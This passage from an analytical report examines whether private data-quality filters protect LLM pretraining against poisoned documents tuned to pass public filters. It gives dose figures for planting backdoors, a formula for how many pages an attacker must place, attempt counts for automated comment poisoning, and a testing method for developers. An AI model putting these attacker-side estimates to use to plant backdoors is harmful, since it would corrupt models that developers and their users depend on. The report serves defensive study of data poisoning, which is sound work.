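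Fluent poison that could pass a filter may require more than 250 documents. Graf and colleagues apply that figure, from an experiment by Souly and colleagues, to comments. But their comments averaged 38 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much text as the poison that worked.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on short texts that favoured one brand over a rival. Their smallest dose for a model of 1.3 billion parameters was 0.001% of about 52 billion training tokens, or roughly 10,000 such texts. With that dose, the model preferred the favoured brand in 63.7% of cases, up from 52.5%. After instruction tuning on clean data, the gap between the poisoned and the clean model shrank to 2.3 points. Later training removed the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining,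 but other researchers have found backdoors that survive it, so a developer should not count on later training to remove the effect.

### From a transfer rate to a number of documents

If an attacker needs n documents in the corpus and a share t of tuned documents passes the private filter, the number to place is, on average,

N = n / t

If an attacker needs n = 250 documents to pass the private filter, a transfer rate of 25% means placing 1,000 documents that already pass the public filter, and a rate of 5% means placing 5,000. The lower rate multiplies the attacker's work by five, but it does not limit how many documents can get through, because the attacker can always place more. The extra work would matter to an attacker who wrote each page by hand or had to get each one past a moderator, but it might barely affect one who generated pages automatically.

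Suppose that 250 documents really are enough, that the public filter keeps every tuned document and that the private one keeps 5%. By the formula, secrecy then changes the outcome only if the attacker places between 250 and roughly 5,000 documents. With fewer, the attack fails against either filter, and with many more, it succeeds against either.

These are averages. If each document passes or fails independently, an attacker who places 5,000 documents has about an even chance of getting 250 through, and needs about 5,500 for a 95% chance. In practice, documents made by the same method are likely to pass or fail together, so a 5% rate averaged over many methods could mean that most methods fail completely and a few work nearly every time. The developer would then be much safer or much less safe than the average suggests, depending on the attacker's method.

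Losses at other stages multiply in the same way. At the end-to-end rate of 0.13%, poisoning 250 pages requires attempts on about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Getting 10,000 comments through, closer to the dose in their own training experiment, would take about 8 million attempts. If a private quality filter had kept 5% of the pages instead of 47.1%, both attempt counts would be about nine times as large, but the developer would also have lost most of the good pages that carry comments.

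In one documented case, a filter with a low pass rate still let a junk page into a training set. Nepenthes is a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb together held 36 pages from one such maze, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. One in 36 is close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages that passed the paper's reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline. One page of nonsense is harmless, but a maze can generate any number of pages, so even a low pass rate could let many through.

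A filter that leaks can still be useful against other kinds of harm. Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine by filtering medical text out of their training data. They found that even low-quality classifiers worked well if the developer set the threshold to reject more text and trained with enough computing power. This is plausible because a model learns medicine from a great deal of text, so a little leakage does limited damage. But the backdoors in the experiment by Souly and colleagues needed a roughly fixed number of documents, so protection against them depends on how many of those documents get through the filter.

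A filter can also raise the share of poison in the remaining data by removing ordinary text. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports this kind of effect for the much smaller datasets that developers use to fine-tune chat models. The researchers mixed harmful examples, optimised to survive quality selection, into ordinary fine-tuning data. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 1.13 for harmfulness before fine-tuning, 2.55 after fine-tuning on the full mixture, and 3.3 when selection had first removed 90% of the data. For pretraining, the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share, and filtering can only lower that number.

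### A private filter that is worse at its job

A private filter could also let through more bad pages than a public one. Suppose a crawl contains 10 million ordinary pages that should be rejected, and an attacker adds 10,000 tuned ones. The public filter keeps 2% of the ordinary bad pages and all the tuned ones, or 210,000 in total. The private filter, trained on fewer labels, keeps 3% of the ordinary bad pages and 5% of the tuned ones, or 300,500 in total.

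| | Ordinary bad pages kept | Tuned pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Public filter | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Private filter | 300,000 | 500 |

The private filter keeps out 9,500 tuned pages but admits 100,000 more ordinary bad ones. The 500 tuned pages that get through are twice the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. If the attacker had added only 4,000 tuned pages, 200 would have got through, and the same loss of quality might have been worth it. The two columns measure different kinds of harm, because an ordinary bad page wastes a little training, while a tuned page may be part of an attack.

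The loss of quality may be small. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, models trained on documents chosen by each of NVIDIA's own two filters alone averaged 58.1 and 58.0, about a point below models trained on documents chosen by FineWeb-Edu's filter. But NVIDIA started from Hugging Face's pages and had two large annotator models to rate them. A small developer that avoided public material altogether might lose more.

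Godey and colleagues found a different trade-off when they hid test questions among web pages. The filters that make training more efficient generally also ranked the hidden questions higher. A developer that optimises its private filter for the usual benchmarks may therefore end up with one that favours much the same text as the best public filters.

### Evidence for each kind of private filter

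The table lists common ways of building or using a filter, with the closest evidence on whether each would let through a page tuned against a public filter.

| What the developer does | Closest evidence | Likely result for a tuned page |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a public filter unchanged | Godey and colleagues: OLMo 2 used the DCLM classifier | Passes; no transfer needed |
| Retrains a linear layer on the same frozen backbone and labels | Arithmetic only: the best solution hardly depends on the seed | Nearly always passes |
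| Changes the annotator model, keeps pages and backbone | Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz: encyclopedic rewrites raised scores on all three such filters, but nobody tuned the pages | Probably passes often |
| Keeps the labels, changes architecture or tokenization | Yuan and colleagues: transfer fell by 15 to 29 points under one attack and 2 to 5 under another | Passes less often; size of the drop uncertain |
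| Changes the pretrained backbone | Eisenstein and colleagues: reward models from other pretraining runs gave lower scores to answers that one model overrated | Probably passes less often |
| Trains on a different criterion | Furniturewala and Zubiaga: 31% to 42% of altered hateful statements also fooled a classifier with a different definition of harm | Depends on whether both filters reward what the edit changed |
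| Trains a filter for another language | Almeida and colleagues and AlOtaibi and colleagues describe such filters but not attacks on them | Unknown |
| Accepts a page if either a public or a private filter does | Su and colleagues: final grade is the highest of three | Passes |
| Accepts a page only if both do | Same overlap data: about a tenth of highly rated pages satisfy both filters | Passes at the private filter's transfer rate, at a large cost in text |

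None of the results in the table come from an experiment in which someone tuned web pages against one quality filter and tested them on another, so a developer that wants to know how often such pages would get past its own filter has to measure it.

### Measuring transfer to one's own filter

A developer is well placed to test its private filter because it already has access to it. It can adapt the experiment proposed earlier for restyled pages, with the private filter as the target and some versions of the pages tuned against several public filters at once. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* used a similar design for fine-tuning data. It tuned examples against one quality selector and tested them on two others.

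The developer should run the versions through its whole pipeline as well as the filter, at the thresholds it actually uses. DCLM's classifier alone scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, while the full DCLM pipeline kept 0.1%, so testing only the classifier would have overstated how much text gets through by hundreds of times. Such a test can also understate how much gets through if a high score exempts a page from other rules, as at NVIDIA.

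The developer should compare the result with the base transfer rate and with the pass rate of the neutral rewrites. If the rewrites pass almost as often as the tuned pages, the problem is that the filter tends to pass tidy prose.

The number of test pages limits what the developer can conclude. If none of m independent pages gets through, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 3/m (at 95% confidence). With 300 pages and no passes, the rate could be 1%, so an attacker might need only 25,000 documents to get 250 into the corpus. Showing that the attacker needs at least 250,000 would take about 3,000 test pages with no passes. Pages made by the same method provide less evidence than independent ones, so the test should include several methods of tuning. The result applies only to those methods, and the developer has to repeat the test whenever it changes a threshold or a new public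 filter appears.

If too many altered pages get past the filter, the developer can also train it on altered text, though the gains may be modest. Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained two hate speech classifiers this way, using small perturbations. Over ten rounds of training, RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts rose from 23% to a peak of 39%, while BERT's began at 32% and never exceeded 35%. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same for both.
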